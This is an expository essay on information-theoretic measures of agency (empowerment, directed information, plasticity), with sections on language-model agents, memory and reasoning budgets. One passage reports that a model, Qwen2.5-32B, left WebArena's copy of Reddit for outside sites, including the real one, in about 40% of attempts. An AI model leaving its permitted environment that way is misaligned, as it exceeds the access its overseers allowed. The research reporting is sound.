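Suppose a robot stands on a large empty grid and can see its own position. At each step it moves one cell north, south, east or west, or stays put. There are 25 possible sequences of two actions, but they lead to only 13 cells, because some sequences, such as north then east and east then north, end in the same place. If the robot picks one sequence for each cell and chooses among these 13 with equal probability, its final position has an entropy of log₂ 13, or 3.70 bits. Since the actions determine that position, the robot's empowerment is also 3.70 bits.

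A robot that picks each move at random falls slightly short of this. It ends up where it started in a fifth of its walks, and its actions carry 3.54 bits. Empowerment is the maximum, so it measures what the robot could do, not what it usually does.

In *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026), Csaky proves that when the actions alone determine the outcome, empowerment equals the logarithm of the number of reachable outcomes. Empowerment therefore depends on the surroundings as well as the robot. In a corner of the grid, the same robot can reach only six cells, so its empowerment is 2.58 bits.

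Empowerment also depends on an agent's sensors. A blindfolded robot can still reach 13 cells, but its empowerment is zero because every series of actions leads to the same observation. In a companion paper, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), Klyubin and colleagues note that empowerment reflects an agent's apparatus only to the extent that the environment connects its motors to its sensors.

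### Agents that react on the way

Most agents adjust their actions to what they see, which can make mutual information a misleading measure of their influence. Suppose the corridor robot goes left after a dark reading and right after a light one, and its moves have no effect on the readings. Its moves and readings still have high mutual information, but only because the readings determine the moves.

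Capdepuy (2010), in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, therefore replaced mutual information with directed information, which James Massey had introduced in 1990. For each step, it counts only what the actions so far add to what the earlier observations already reveal:

I(A → O) = I(A₁; O₁) + I(A₁, A₂; O₂ | O₁) + I(A₁, A₂, A₃; O₃ | O₁, O₂) + …

The vertical bar means "given". For the robot that follows the light, every term is zero, because its moves don't help predict the next reading.

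Directed information compares two series that both start at the beginning and have the same length. Abel and colleagues extended it to any two stretches of time, so it can measure, for example, how much the actions in steps 5 to 10 affect the observations in steps 8 to 20. Their formula also takes as given what happened before the chosen stretch. Otherwise, an early event that caused both an action and a later observation could make it look as if the action had caused the observation.

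They also let the maximum run over a chosen set of agent functions, Λ:

empowerment of Λ = max I(A → O), over all agents in Λ

If Λ contains every agent function for the robot's actions and observations, the formula measures what any controller could achieve. If Λ is the feasible set of a particular machine in a particular body, the formula also accounts for the limits of that machine and body. If Λ contains just one agent, the formula measures the influence that agent actually has. Capdepuy had already distinguished this from empowerment, which measures only potential influence.

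For agents that don't react, Abel and colleagues' definition can give a different result from the 2005 one, although they state that the two agree. The 2005 formula uses only the last observation, which gives 3.70 bits on the grid. The later definition also uses the robot's position after the first step. The two positions together reveal both actions, so it gives log₂ 25, or 4.64 bits.

### Two limits with the same score

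Taking agents out of Λ can't raise empowerment, because the best agent in the smaller set was already in the larger one:

if Λ′ is part of Λ, then max over Λ′ ≤ max over Λ

For example, suppose the grid robot's wheels can only roll east and west. In two steps it can reach five cells, all in one row, and its empowerment by the 2005 formula falls from 3.70 bits to log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. Now suppose its wheels work in every direction but its controller can only repeat its first action. It can go two cells in any of the four directions or stay where it is, which also gives five cells and 2.32 bits.

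Anyone who knew only the score couldn't tell whether to repair the wheels or the controller. The two robots also differ in where they can go, since the one with limited wheels can never go north and the one with the limited controller can never stop on a neighbouring cell.

Counting both observations distinguishes the two robots. The one with limited wheels can trace nine different paths, or 3.17 bits, while the one that repeats itself still has only five, or 2.32 bits. But a single number doesn't show which part of the robot causes the loss. To find out, one has to remove each limit in turn and recalculate.

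### Bits per joule

The two robots also use different amounts of energy. In *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) propose measuring how much empowerment an agent can get from a given energy budget:

empowerment on budget E = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Oₙ), over action probabilities whose average energy use is at most E

Suppose each move on the grid takes one joule and staying put takes nothing. To reach its full score, the unrestricted robot has to end on all 13 cells equally often. Eight of them are two moves away and four are one move away, so it uses an average of 20/13, or about 1.54, joules. If it can use only one joule on average, it does best by favouring the nearer cells. The table compares the three robots.

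| Robot | Highest score | Energy it takes | Highest score on 1 joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| All moves | 3.70 bits | 1.54 J | 3.27 bits |
| East and west only | 2.32 bits | 1.20 J | 2.27 bits |
| Repeats its first action | 2.32 bits | 1.60 J | 2.00 bits |

The robot that repeats its first action loses more on a small budget because it can't make a one-joule trip. This comparison restricts the set of agents as well as the energy budget. Takahashi and Hayashi let the action sequence vary freely, because they treat empowerment as a property of the body and its surroundings, not of a particular controller. By their definition, the robot with the poor controller would score the same as the unrestricted one.

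Dividing bits by joules can give odd results when an action takes no energy. With an average budget of 0.1 joules, the unrestricted robot stays put most of the time and still gets 0.68 bits, or 6.8 bits per joule, compared with 2.4 at its full score. This ratio grows without limit as the budget shrinks. Takahashi and Hayashi warn about this and recommend reporting the whole curve of empowerment against energy and counting the energy used for computing, sensing and idling. If the robot's electronics used ten joules during the two steps, its full score would be only 0.32 bits per joule.

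They compare such figures with a physical limit, the minimum energy needed to reset one bit of memory. At room temperature, this corresponds to about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule. Real machines are so far below this level that it doesn't limit them in practice.

### A door that opens half the time

An agent can score high on influence and still be unable to get what it wants. In an example that isn't from any of these papers, a lamp lights up red or blue with equal probability, then goes out. The agent then presses a red or a blue button, and a door opens only if the button matches the lamp.

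An agent that has forgotten the colour presses at random, and the door opens half the time. Its directed information is still one bit, the maximum. Directed information takes the earlier observations as given, so it measures how much the button press tells someone who remembers the colour about the door. Before the press, that person considers the door equally likely to open or stay shut, and seeing the press tells them which will happen. The agent has forgotten the colour, so it can't open the door at will.

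An agent that remembers the colour and always presses the matching button opens the door every time. Its directed information is zero, because anyone who saw the lamp already knows what will happen and learns nothing from the press.

Empowerment is defined as the maximum over a set of agents, and here it is one bit with or without memory, since an agent with memory can also press at random. Abel and colleagues write that restricting an agent's actions, computing or memory will reduce its empowerment, but the inequality guarantees only that empowerment won't rise. Here it stays the same, although the agent without memory can no longer open the door when it wants to.

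The 2005 formula doesn't measure the loss either. It gives zero for both agents, because a button chosen before the lamp lights up matches the lamp half the time, whichever button it is.

One can measure control more directly by giving the agent an order, either "open" or "keep shut" with equal probability, and calculating how much information the state of the door then gives about the order. The agent that remembers the colour scores one bit, and the one that has forgotten it scores zero. Csaky mentions a similar option, letting the agent choose among whole rules for acting instead of among series of actions. With memory, it can choose between "match the lamp" and "don't match the lamp", which determines whether the door opens. Without memory, it can choose only between "press red" and "press blue", which doesn't affect how often the door opens.

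Even an agent with full control may control the wrong thing. In one of Csaky's test problems, an agent can either learn a hidden value with 16 possibilities or take control of an irrelevant variable with 256 settings. An agent that maximises empowerment chooses the irrelevant variable, because controlling 256 outcomes gives it eight bits of empowerment. When it needs the hidden value, it has to guess and is right one time in 16. An agent that gets no credit for controlling irrelevant things learns the value and is right every time. Csaky built the problem to produce this failure, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how common it is.

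### Plasticity and its mirror

In neuroscience, plasticity usually means that experience can change the connections between nerve cells. In machine learning, researchers often study its loss, when a neural network that has trained for a long time gets worse at learning anything new. Abel and colleagues define plasticity by behaviour alone. It is the directed information from an agent's observations to its actions, for whichever environment in a given set makes this information largest:

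plasticity of an agent = max I(O → A), over all environments in the set

If the set contains just one environment, the result is the influence that the agent's observations there actually have on its actions.

An agent has plasticity in an environment only if, at some step, its action is easier to predict from its past actions and observations than from its past actions alone. It has none if it always does the same thing, acts based only on the step number, or follows a plan made in advance. The agent that always opens the door has one bit of plasticity because the lamp's colour determines which button it presses, while the agent that has forgotten the colour has none.

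Empowerment and plasticity are the same quantity seen from opposite sides. An agent turns observations into actions, and an environment turns actions into observations. If we swap the labels, the environment becomes an agent whose actions are what the original agent observes. The influence of the environment on the agent is therefore the agent's plasticity and also the environment's empowerment:

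plasticity of the agent = empowerment of the environment

empowerment of the agent = plasticity of the environment

Abel and colleagues give the example of two poker players, Alice and Bob. Each player's actions are the other's observations, so Alice's plasticity equals Bob's empowerment. A player with more chips can make a wider range of bets, which gives that player more empowerment and lets the opponent be more plastic. The equality also means that an agent, however it is designed, cannot influence an environment that does not respond to its actions.

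They speculate that a system is an agent if and only if its empowerment and plasticity are both above zero. A thermostat in a draughty house passes this test, since it both responds to the temperature and changes it. But if we measure actual behaviour, the agent that opens the door every time fails the test, because its directed information to the door is zero. So the test seems to require a set of agents or environments that shows what the agent could have done.

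### Levers and lights

An agent can't have the most influence and the most plasticity at the same time. Abel and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse in a row of rooms, numbered from 0 to n. Each room has a light and a lever, and the mouse sees only the light in the room it is in. In room i, pulling the lever determines the light's next state with probability i/n, and otherwise the next state is random. The mouse therefore has no control over the light in room 0 and full control in room n.

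Suppose there are five rooms and the mouse stays in one of them. At each step it sets the lever to "on" or "off", and the light then either matches the lever or turns on or off with equal probability. One mouse ignores the light and sets the lever at random. Another sets the lever to whatever the light last showed. The table gives their long-run scores per step.

| Room | Chance that the light follows the lever | Influence of the mouse that acts at random | Plasticity of the mouse that copies |
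|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| 1 | 25% | 0.05 bits | 0.95 bits |
| 2 | 50% | 0.19 bits | 0.81 bits |
| 3 | 75% | 0.46 bits | 0.54 bits |
| 4 | 100% | 1 bit | 0 bits |

No mouse can beat these scores in any room. In room 0, the light shows something new at every step, and the mouse that copies it passes all of it on to the lever. In room 4, the light shows only what the mouse has just done, so the mouse has nothing to react to.

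The mouse that acts at random has no plasticity in any room. The copying mouse has no influence in any room, even room 3, where the light usually follows the mouse's lever. Anyone who has seen the light so far already knows where the mouse will set the lever, so the lever adds no information.

The general bound comes from a conservation law. James and Peter Massey proved in 2005 that the information flowing from one series to another, plus the information flowing back, equals the mutual information between them. Abel and colleagues extended this to any two stretches of time. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of either series, so over n steps

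influence + plasticity ≤ n × (log₂ of the number of actions or of observations, whichever is smaller)

With two lever settings and two states of the light, the sum is at most one bit per step. The paper's formula sets this limit slightly too low because it counts the steps from a to b as b − a instead of b − a + 1. For a single step, the formula gives a limit of zero, but the mouse in room 4 has one bit of influence after one step.

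How much this bound matters depends on how many actions and observations are available to the agent. A robot with 1,000 possible actions and 1,000 possible observations has a limit of about ten bits per step, which leaves plenty of room for both influence and plasticity. The bound applies to one agent's influence and plasticity over the same stretches of time, so the mouse can watch the light from room 0 for a while, then go to room 4 and set it. Abel and colleagues suggest that agents may alternate between plasticity and influence in this way.

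Csaky proves a version of the bound for agents that have many actions and observations but a narrow connection to the world. If everything that links the actions to the observations passes through a record of at most b bits, then influence and plasticity together can't exceed b bits, however many steps the agent takes. An agent that uses most of those bits to control things has few left for finding things out. A designer can increase b, but the bound doesn't specify how the agent should divide the bits between the two uses.

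### How far back an observation can reach

A limit that shrinks the feasible set removes some agent functions and leaves the rest unchanged. It therefore doesn't change the plasticity of any remaining agent, but it can lower the highest plasticity in the set.

For example, when the corridor robot's readings are random, its first reading can carry at most one bit of information into its third move. Losing its memory reduces that maximum to zero but doesn't change the plasticity of the eight rules it can still follow.

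A small memory limits how far back the influence of an observation can reach. Suppose an agent has m memory states. At any moment, whatever its future actions owe to earlier observations has to pass through its present state. A state with m possible values can carry at most log₂ m bits, so

information from earlier observations to later actions ≤ log₂ m

An agent with eight states can pass on at most three bits about what it has seen. The limit can be higher if the world stores some of the information, as footprints did for the walker at the storeroom.

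The limit doesn't apply to the latest observation, which the agent can use directly, so an agent that remembers nothing can still have a high total plasticity. The mouse that copies the light, for example, needs only one memory state, which holds log₂ 1 = 0 bits. Its plasticity in room 0 is still one bit per step, or 1,000 bits over 1,000 steps, because each flash of the light affects its next action.

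Csaky applies such limits in reverse to show how much memory and action a task requires. Suppose four lights behind a screen are each on or off, with all 16 patterns equally likely. An agent needs at least 16 memory states, or four bits, to look behind the screen and later name the pattern. It needs at least 16 different sequences of actions to be able to produce any pattern on demand.

An agent that only has to predict the lights can avoid the memory requirement by switching them all off and predicting that they are off. It never needs to know or remember the original pattern. Csaky calls this overwriting, and proves that an agent can have arbitrarily high empowerment while knowing nothing about the hidden state, or know the hidden state perfectly while having no empowerment. Anyone testing how well an agent predicts therefore needs to check whether it found out the answer or made the answer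 true.

### Worlds without chance

The definition of plasticity implies that every agent has zero plasticity in a deterministic environment, where the same actions always lead to the same observations. This is true even if what the agent observes affects what it does. Suppose a mouse runs through a maze that never changes and turns away whenever it sees a wall. Anyone who knows the maze and the mouse's past moves can work out what it has seen, so its observations add no information beyond those moves.

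Abel and colleagues defend this result by arguing that, from the agent's point of view, such an environment couldn't have turned out any other way, so the agent has nothing to adapt to.

A set of different mazes doesn't solve the problem, even though the mouse would behave differently in each, because the definition takes the maximum over single environments. The mouse's plasticity is zero in every maze, so the maximum is also zero. If a coin toss picks one of two mazes before the mouse starts, however, the coin toss and the two mazes together make up one environment that involves chance. If the mouse then uses its first sight of a wall to decide which way to turn, its plasticity is one bit.

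This matters for learning experiments in which researchers repeatedly change an agent's task, for example by shuffling the labels on pictures or switching to another Atari game. Abel and colleagues suggest treating each changed version as one member of a set of environments. But if every version is deterministic, the agent will score zero for adaptability however well it adapts to each. The random choice of version has to be part of the environment, as when the coin picks the maze. Csaky's theory is set up this way, with deterministic worlds in which chance comes only from uncertainty about their hidden starting conditions.

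Abel and colleagues also propose another solution, measuring how observations affect the agent's internal state instead of its actions. They consider this especially promising for agents with limited resources. An agent that can store only five observations can't know everything that has happened by the seventh step, so a deterministic world may look random to it.

This helps in some cases, such as when a mouse turns left or right at random in a fixed maze, finds cheese on one side and a wall on the other, and remembers which it found. Its memory beforehand doesn't determine what it will find, so the observation carries one bit into its memory. But if the mouse is deterministic too, every run is the same. Its memory then has no entropy and can't receive any information in this sense, however much it stores. Measuring what such a mouse learns would require starting from the mouse's own uncertainty,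 which Abel and colleagues leave to later work.

Measuring the effect on memory also doesn't show how much the agent keeps. If the corridor robot has two states and always stores its latest reading, random readings carry one bit into its memory at every step. The total after 100 steps is 100 bits, but the robot still remembers only one.

### An agent that looks for noise

If plasticity is useful, a designer might want an agent that increases it. In preliminary work, Lucas and Precup (2026), in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, show how to compute such an agent for small problems. A Bellman equation gives the value of a situation as the reward from the next step plus the value of what follows. Theirs uses information as the reward:

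V(s, a) = max E[ log( π(a′ | s, a, s′) / q(a′ | s, a) ) + γ V(s′, a′) ]

The agent takes action a in state s, then sees the new state s′ and takes action a′. π is the probability that it takes a′ after seeing s′, and q is the probability of a′ before s′ is known. The average of the logarithm of π/q is the number of bits of information that the new state gives about the next action. The factor γ, which is below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

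Lucas and Precup prove that this equation has exactly one solution and that an agent can reach it without choosing actions at random. This makes sense because random choices would weaken the link between what the agent sees and what it does. The computation is still hard because q depends on what the agent would do in every possible new state. With three actions and five possible new states, there are 3⁵ = 243 combinations to compare for each earlier state and action.

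The first test of the method used a world with two states and two actions, where the agent could control what happened next in only one of the states. The method converged on an agent with about 0.92 bits of plasticity and no influence, which always took one action in the first state and the other action in the second. The agent with the most influence in the same world chose its actions partly at random. These are the same two kinds of agent as in the door example.

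The equation doesn't exactly match the original definition. Lucas and Precup found agents that were equally good by the equation but had different amounts of plasticity by the definition.

In the largest test, the agent could cross one bridge to a room where it could move freely or another to a room where every action sent it to a random cell. It headed for the random room. The equation rewards this because when an agent reacts differently to each cell, its actions carry new information at every step. But in that room the agent can learn only that it could end up anywhere, and its actions make no difference.

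Lucas and Precup want agents to keep both plasticity and empowerment above some minimum as they go on learning, rather than maximise plasticity alone. Even this may not be enough, because plasticity rises whenever an agent reacts to something unpredictable, as in the random room, whether or not it learns anything. *Artificial Agency Program* (Csaky, 2026) makes a similar point and recommends reporting plasticity together with a measure of how much the agent's internal settings have changed, such as the number of learning steps it has taken. With both measures reported, the mouse that copies the light would show high plasticity but no learning.

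Csaky also proposes a different reward for exploring agents, based on how much their predictions improve. An agent with this reward would have little reason to stay in the random room, because once it had learned that every cell was equally likely, its predictions couldn't improve further and the reward would stop.

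## Language-model agents with memory and reasoning steps removed

For the grid robot and the mouse, one can list every state and calculate influence exactly. A language-model agent reads a description of its situation, such as the text of a web page, and writes its next action, so nobody can list everything it might read or write. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026) developed a way to estimate such an agent's influence from records of its behaviour. They also removed parts of the agent's memory and its written reasoning and measured how much influence it lost.

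### What an agent achieves and what its surroundings permit

Their main measure, effective empowerment, is the information that an agent's present action gives about a later state, for someone who already knows the present state:

effective empowerment = average of log₂ [ P(later state | state, action) / P(later state | state) ]

The later state is a random number of steps ahead, and nearer states are more likely. The average is over the states the agent actually visits and the actions it takes. Unlike the original definition of empowerment, the formula does not take a maximum.

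Suppose a robot starts in the middle of a five-cell corridor with a door at each end and is told to go to one of the doors, chosen at random. Let the later state be the door it reaches first. If the robot follows its orders, a first move to the left raises the probability that it reaches the left door first from 0.5 to 1. The ratio is 1/0.5, so its effective empowerment is one bit. A robot that picks every move at random reaches the left door first 75% of the time after a first move to the left, and scores 0.19 bits. A robot that always goes to the left door scores zero, however reliably it gets there, because its action never varies. The measure therefore works best for agents with varied goals. Song and colleagues drew the goals in their games at random, though the estimator uses only the observations and actions.

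To calculate the maximum for the same surroundings, the channel capacity, Song and colleagues use the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, a standard method for communication channels. From a given starting state, they sample many sequences of moves and record how often each later state follows each first action. The algorithm gives every first action a probability p(a), then repeatedly adjusts it:

new p(a) = p(a) × 2^D(a) / Z

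D(a) measures, in bits, how much the later states after action a differ from the average over all actions, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each round makes actions with distinctive results more likely, and the calculation stops when a round changes the information by less than a millionth of a bit.

The method maximises over the first action only. Song and colleagues sample the later moves instead of choosing them for the greatest effect. If those moves are random, the method gives 0.19 bits for the corridor, although the robot that follows its orders gets a full bit. The result is a useful reference level for a game, but an agent that plans ahead could exceed it.

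### Estimating influence from text

When states have fixed labels, one can estimate effective empowerment by counting how often each later state follows each action. Counting is unreliable when states are described in text. "The agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" describe the same position, but a simple count treats them as two states.

Song and colleagues' program, EELMA, uses a text encoder to turn each observation and action into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then trains small neural networks to pick out the observation that really came later from a batch that also contains observations from other games. The networks do this once with the present observation alone and once with the action as well. Each possible match gets a score, and the estimate is

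average of [ score with the action − score without it ]

If knowing the action makes the true later observation much easier to pick out, the action had a large influence.

In simple games, where counting also works, EELMA and counting ranked states in much the same order, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94. EELMA's averages were less accurate. For the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, its average was 0.223 bits, compared with 0.295 from counting. When a language model reworded the descriptions of the puzzle, EELMA's average fell to 0.025 bits, although rewording hardly changed the average for a grid game. Some estimates were negative, which is impossible for true mutual information.

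### Two games

One test game was a 4-by-4 grid with six movable boxes, where the agent had to reach a given cell. The other was the Tower of Hanoi with four disks on three rods, where the agent moved one disk at a time and could never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Song and colleagues recorded 1,600 games on the grid and 800 of the Tower of Hanoi, with random starting positions and goals.

Written reasoning was removed by leaving out the instruction to think step by step before acting. Effective empowerment then fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. To vary memory, the agent was shown its own responses from the last zero to three steps. In the Tower of Hanoi, effective empowerment rose from about 0.3 bits with no earlier steps to about 0.4 with three.

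The rise of 0.1 bits is not much larger than the estimator's error of about 0.07 bits for the same puzzle. The error would cancel out if it were the same at every memory length, but it may have varied. The agents' average reward, which doesn't depend on the estimator, also rose with memory, so the improvement is probably real.

The agents also had less influence in harder games. When the number of boxes rose from four to seven, or the number of disks from three to five, reward fell, and so did effective empowerment relative to the calculated capacity. The puzzle's rules are the same for any number of disks, and Song and colleagues suspect that people who understood the rules would be less affected, but they didn't test any people.

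### Websites and a hidden password

They also tested four models on WebArena, which has copies of real websites where agents do tasks such as finding a printer's price range. On three of the four sites, models with higher effective empowerment generally earned more reward. There was no such relation on the shopping site, perhaps because reasoning about prices was harder than reaching the right page. Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was only 0.39.

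The model Qwen2.5-32B scored well on influence but badly on tasks on the copy of Reddit. In about 40% of its attempts, it left the copy for outside sites, including the real Reddit, and so reached many different pages that didn't help with the tasks.

In another test, the agent had to find a username and password on one page and enter them on another. GPT-4o with a memory of one earlier step logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Without memory, it failed on all 20 attempts. The smaller GPT-4o-mini, with the same one-step memory, failed on all 182. Entering a valid password had an average estimated influence of 0.154 bits, compared with −0.112 for invalid attempts, so the estimator identified the step that gave the agent access to the rest of the site.

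### A larger feasible set, or better use of it

An agent with more memory could do better because it can follow rules that were impossible before, or because it follows a better rule among those it could already follow. Effective empowerment would rise in both cases because it measures what one agent does, so we can't use its correlation with reward to distinguish between these explanations.

The two games give some reason to favour better use. At every step, the agent knows its goal and sees where all the boxes or disks are, and the best move depends only on these. In the Tower of Hanoi there are 81 possible arrangements, so a complete rule needs one move for each of 81 × 80 = 6,480 pairs of present arrangement and goal. Perfect play doesn't need the rules that memory adds to the feasible set, such as "never undo the last move".

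Memory may still have saved the model work, because an earlier response can contain a plan, and continuing a plan is easier than working it out again at every step. Without those notes, perhaps no instructions would have enabled the model to find the best move in a single response. In that case, the extra memory would have usefully enlarged the feasible set by supplying the results of earlier computation rather than missing facts.

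The login test is different because the password isn't visible on the page where the agent needs it. An agent without memory would have to carry it there some other way, for example by writing it into the web address, as the walker used footprints. Without such a trick, an agent needs memory to follow a rule that depends on the password. One step of memory is enough, because the agent can keep a fact indefinitely by copying it into each new response. GPT-4o-mini's failures show that an agent with room for the password may still fail to use it.

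Removing a model's written reasoning also reduces how much it computes, because a transformer, the kind of network behind these models, does a fixed amount of computing for each token it produces. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) compares written reasoning with meaningless filler, such as a row of dots. Filler lets a transformer solve some problems it otherwise couldn't, but unlike written reasoning, it can't take the network beyond TC⁰, a class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve. These results concern problems that grow without limit, however, and a large enough network could in principle store all 6,480 moves for the four-disk puzzle.

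Several controls would help to separate the explanations:

- Train the restricted agent, or try many different prompts. If it then matches the agent with memory, the better rule was already feasible, as it was for the language model that improved at Snake after retraining.
- Replace the agent's earlier responses with text of the same length from another game. An improvement that remains can't come from remembered facts or plans.
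- Replace written reasoning with filler. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) used this control on questions that require adding two facts. Fifty counting tokens raised the accuracy of one model, Kimi K2, from 27.3% to 35.6%, so extra computing can help even when the added text has no relevant content.
- Hide part of the puzzle, so that the best move depends on something the agent saw earlier. If memory then helps much more, the agent is using it for missing facts.

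In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared an agent navigating a grid with the best possible policies and examined its network's internal signals. The network encoded a rough map with the agent's position and the goal, and the agent's actions broadly fitted that map. If a memoryless agent played badly while its network encoded the relevant facts accurately, the problem would be in how the agent used those facts.

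*Memorilla* (2026) added a compact memory to a language model whose weights stayed fixed, and tested it on text adventure games. The average success rate was 0.186 when the model read the full history and 0.153 when it used an untrained memory. Training the memory raised the rate from 0.153 to 0.242 without making the memory larger, so the gain came from learning what to store and how to use it.

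### The same model with a smaller budget

The strongest recent evidence on memory comes from *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026), which tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on six sets of long tasks, including repairing software and looking up facts in several articles. When a model's context (all the text it can use at one moment) approached a set limit, the model wrote a summary and began again with only the task and that summary. The limits ranged from 8,000 to 48,000 tokens. Accuracy ranged from 3.7 percentage points lower to 5.6 points higher than with the full history.

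Many of these limits were fairly loose. On two of the test sets, the typical full history was only 17,000 to 32,000 tokens, so a limit of 48,000 often made no difference. A stricter version made the model discard its conversation after every action and keep only a summary.

| Model and test | Accuracy with full history | Accuracy with one action at a time | Median longest context, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
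| Opus 4.5, SWE-bench Verified | 70.0% | 70.2% | 32,000 → 8,000 |
| Opus 4.5, Terminal-Bench | 47.2% | 51.8% | 27,000 → 9,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, SWE-bench Verified | 84.4% | 82.4% | 18,000 → 7,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terminal-Bench | 87.6% | 84.3% | 17,000 → 8,000 |

Terminal-Bench has 89 tasks, so GPT-5.6 Sol's loss there amounts to three tasks. On these tests, then, the models needed little of the history they normally keep. It also helped that any file they changed stayed changed after they discarded the conversation.

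Belcak and colleagues describe a task that an agent with a short context must eventually fail. The agent watches a long series of coin tosses and later has to report a particular one. A summary of fixed length can't record them all. The agent could solve this by saving every toss in a searchable file, but the file would then be part of its memory.

Cutting context did more harm in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026), which covered nine mostly older models. On the same artificial tasks, such as tracking account balances, each doubling of the number of steps reduced the odds of success by about 36% with the full history and about 50% with a shortened one. Older models may be worse at writing or using summaries, and tracking balances tolerates fewer omissions than software repair, where the agent can reread the files.

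How much a larger reasoning budget helps also depends on the model. *Claw-Eval* (2026) tested two models at low, medium and high reasoning settings on 161 tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 32.3% at the low setting to 55.9% at the high setting, while GPT-5.4's rose only from 57.8% to 60.2%.

More reasoning can coincide with worse results. In *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a web agent's success rate rose from about 24.3% with a reasoning budget of 256 tokens to 32.5% with 8,192, then fell to about 26% with 16,384. If the budget is only an upper limit, an agent with a larger one can still do everything it could before, because it can stop at 8,192 tokens. The drop must then come from how the agent used the extra tokens, unless it was due to chance.

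### Correct for the resources available

If results depend so much on budget, it seems unfair to judge an agent as though it had no limits. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) draws on Simon to suggest that we may need to judge a decision relative to the information, time and resources the agent had at the time. An agent could then behave correctly and still fail to reach its goal.

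An operator who allows an agent ten seconds to check a large payment could excuse almost any mistake as reasonable for ten seconds' work. Judging the decision and the budget separately removes that excuse. With the original quick, medium and slow procedures, a perfect mail sorter scores 1, the best program for the real machine scores 0.25, and a program that runs only quick scores 0.16. Of that last program's 0.84 shortfall, 0.75 comes from the machine's limits, which whoever chose the machine has to justify, and 0.09 comes from the program's design, which is the designer's responsibility.

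Nobody knows the best score a language-model agent could achieve within a given budget, but one can raise the budget and see what changes. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) asked agents to turn their own abilities into cheap, reusable tools, with a limit of 5 million tokens. Many reached the limit. When it no longer stopped them, some improved substantially, but most still fell short for other reasons. Reaching a limit is therefore weak evidence that the limit caused the failure. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model reached its limit of 2.5 million tokens on about 81% of the security challenges it failed, yet a much larger budget hardly raised its success rate.

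An agent could also recognise that its budget is too small and ask for more or stop. *BAGEN* (2026) asked models to estimate the budget a task still needed or answer "impossible". On one set of search tasks, GPT-5.2 wrongly gave up on none of 324 runs, but it didn't stop any of the 41 runs that failed.

One of Foster's proposed criteria, a safety envelope, applies regardless of the agent's resources. The envelope is a set of states that the agent must never leave, whatever its goal. If deleting a customer's records would take the agent outside the envelope, deleting them is incorrect even if the agent had no time to check. An agent that makes up its plans as it goes is hard to verify in advance, so Foster recommends that a small, trusted program outside the agent block such actions.

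## An agent computed inside its own world

Even with a larger token budget, a language model may still be too small for its surroundings. In 2024 the computer scientists Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton proposed the big world hypothesis, that the world is so much bigger than any agent that no agent can represent all of it. According to *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024), a small agent in such a world has to take in, keep and discard the right information. It may do better by continually adapting to its current circumstances than by settling on one solution. Researchers call the study of agents that keep adapting in this way continual learning.

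### One stored number

Suppose an agent has to guess a target that starts at 0 and switches between 0 and 1 every 100 steps. It sees the target after each guess, and it can store only one number, its next guess. Its score is the mean squared error, the average squared distance between guess and target. If the guess never changes, the best choice is 0.5, which gives an error of 0.25.

Another agent moves its guess a tenth of the way towards the target at each step:

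new guess = old guess + 0.1 × (target − old guess)

Just after a switch, this agent's guess is off by almost 1, then by 0.9, then by 0.81. The squared errors add up to about 5.3 over 100 steps, so the mean squared error is about 0.053. Adjusting a guess in this way is called tracking.

With exact readings, an agent that copies the latest target does better still, because it is wrong only once in 100 steps. Small steps become useful when the readings are noisy. The last column of the table shows the error against the true target when each reading includes random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5.

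| Fraction moved each step | Error with exact readings | Error with noisy readings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (guess fixed at 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.233 | 0.234 |
| 0.1 | 0.053 | 0.066 |
| 0.2 | 0.028 | 0.056 |
| 0.5 | 0.013 | 0.097 |
| 1 (copy the latest reading) | 0.010 | 0.260 |

An agent with 200 states would not need to track, because it could count through the whole cycle and never guess wrong. The target follows a fixed rule, so the small agent has to keep adjusting only because its memory is limited. Sutton, Koop and Silver made this point earlier, in 2007.

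### A cap on what the agent retains

In *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Kumar, Marklund and colleagues define the aim of continual learning as earning the highest long-run average reward within a limit on computation. Suppose electricity prices alternate between two seasonal patterns. A large neural network can learn both and then stop learning, but a network with room for only one has to relearn each pattern when its season returns. Kumar and colleagues compare the smaller network to a person who relearns every year how to fill in a tax form.

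In a smaller example, each new bit differs from the last with a fixed but unknown probability p, and the agent has to predict the next bit. An agent with enough memory can estimate p and then always predict whichever is more likely, a change or no change. If p is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, this agent is eventually right 75% of the time on average. An agent that stores only the latest bit can't keep an estimate of p, so it is right 50% of the time on average, however long it runs.

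To analyse such losses, Kumar and colleagues replace the limit on computing with a cap on the information an agent's state can hold. Some information in the history would help the agent predict, but its state doesn't contain it. If the agent makes the best possible use of its state, this missing information is its whole error. In the long run, under some simplifying assumptions, the error has two parts:

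forgetting = I(future; previous state | new state, latest observation)

implasticity = I(future; latest observation | new state)

Forgetting is useful information that the agent had a moment ago and has lost. Implasticity is useful information that the agent failed to take in from its latest observation. Unlike plasticity in the mouse's row of rooms, implasticity includes only information that would improve predictions.

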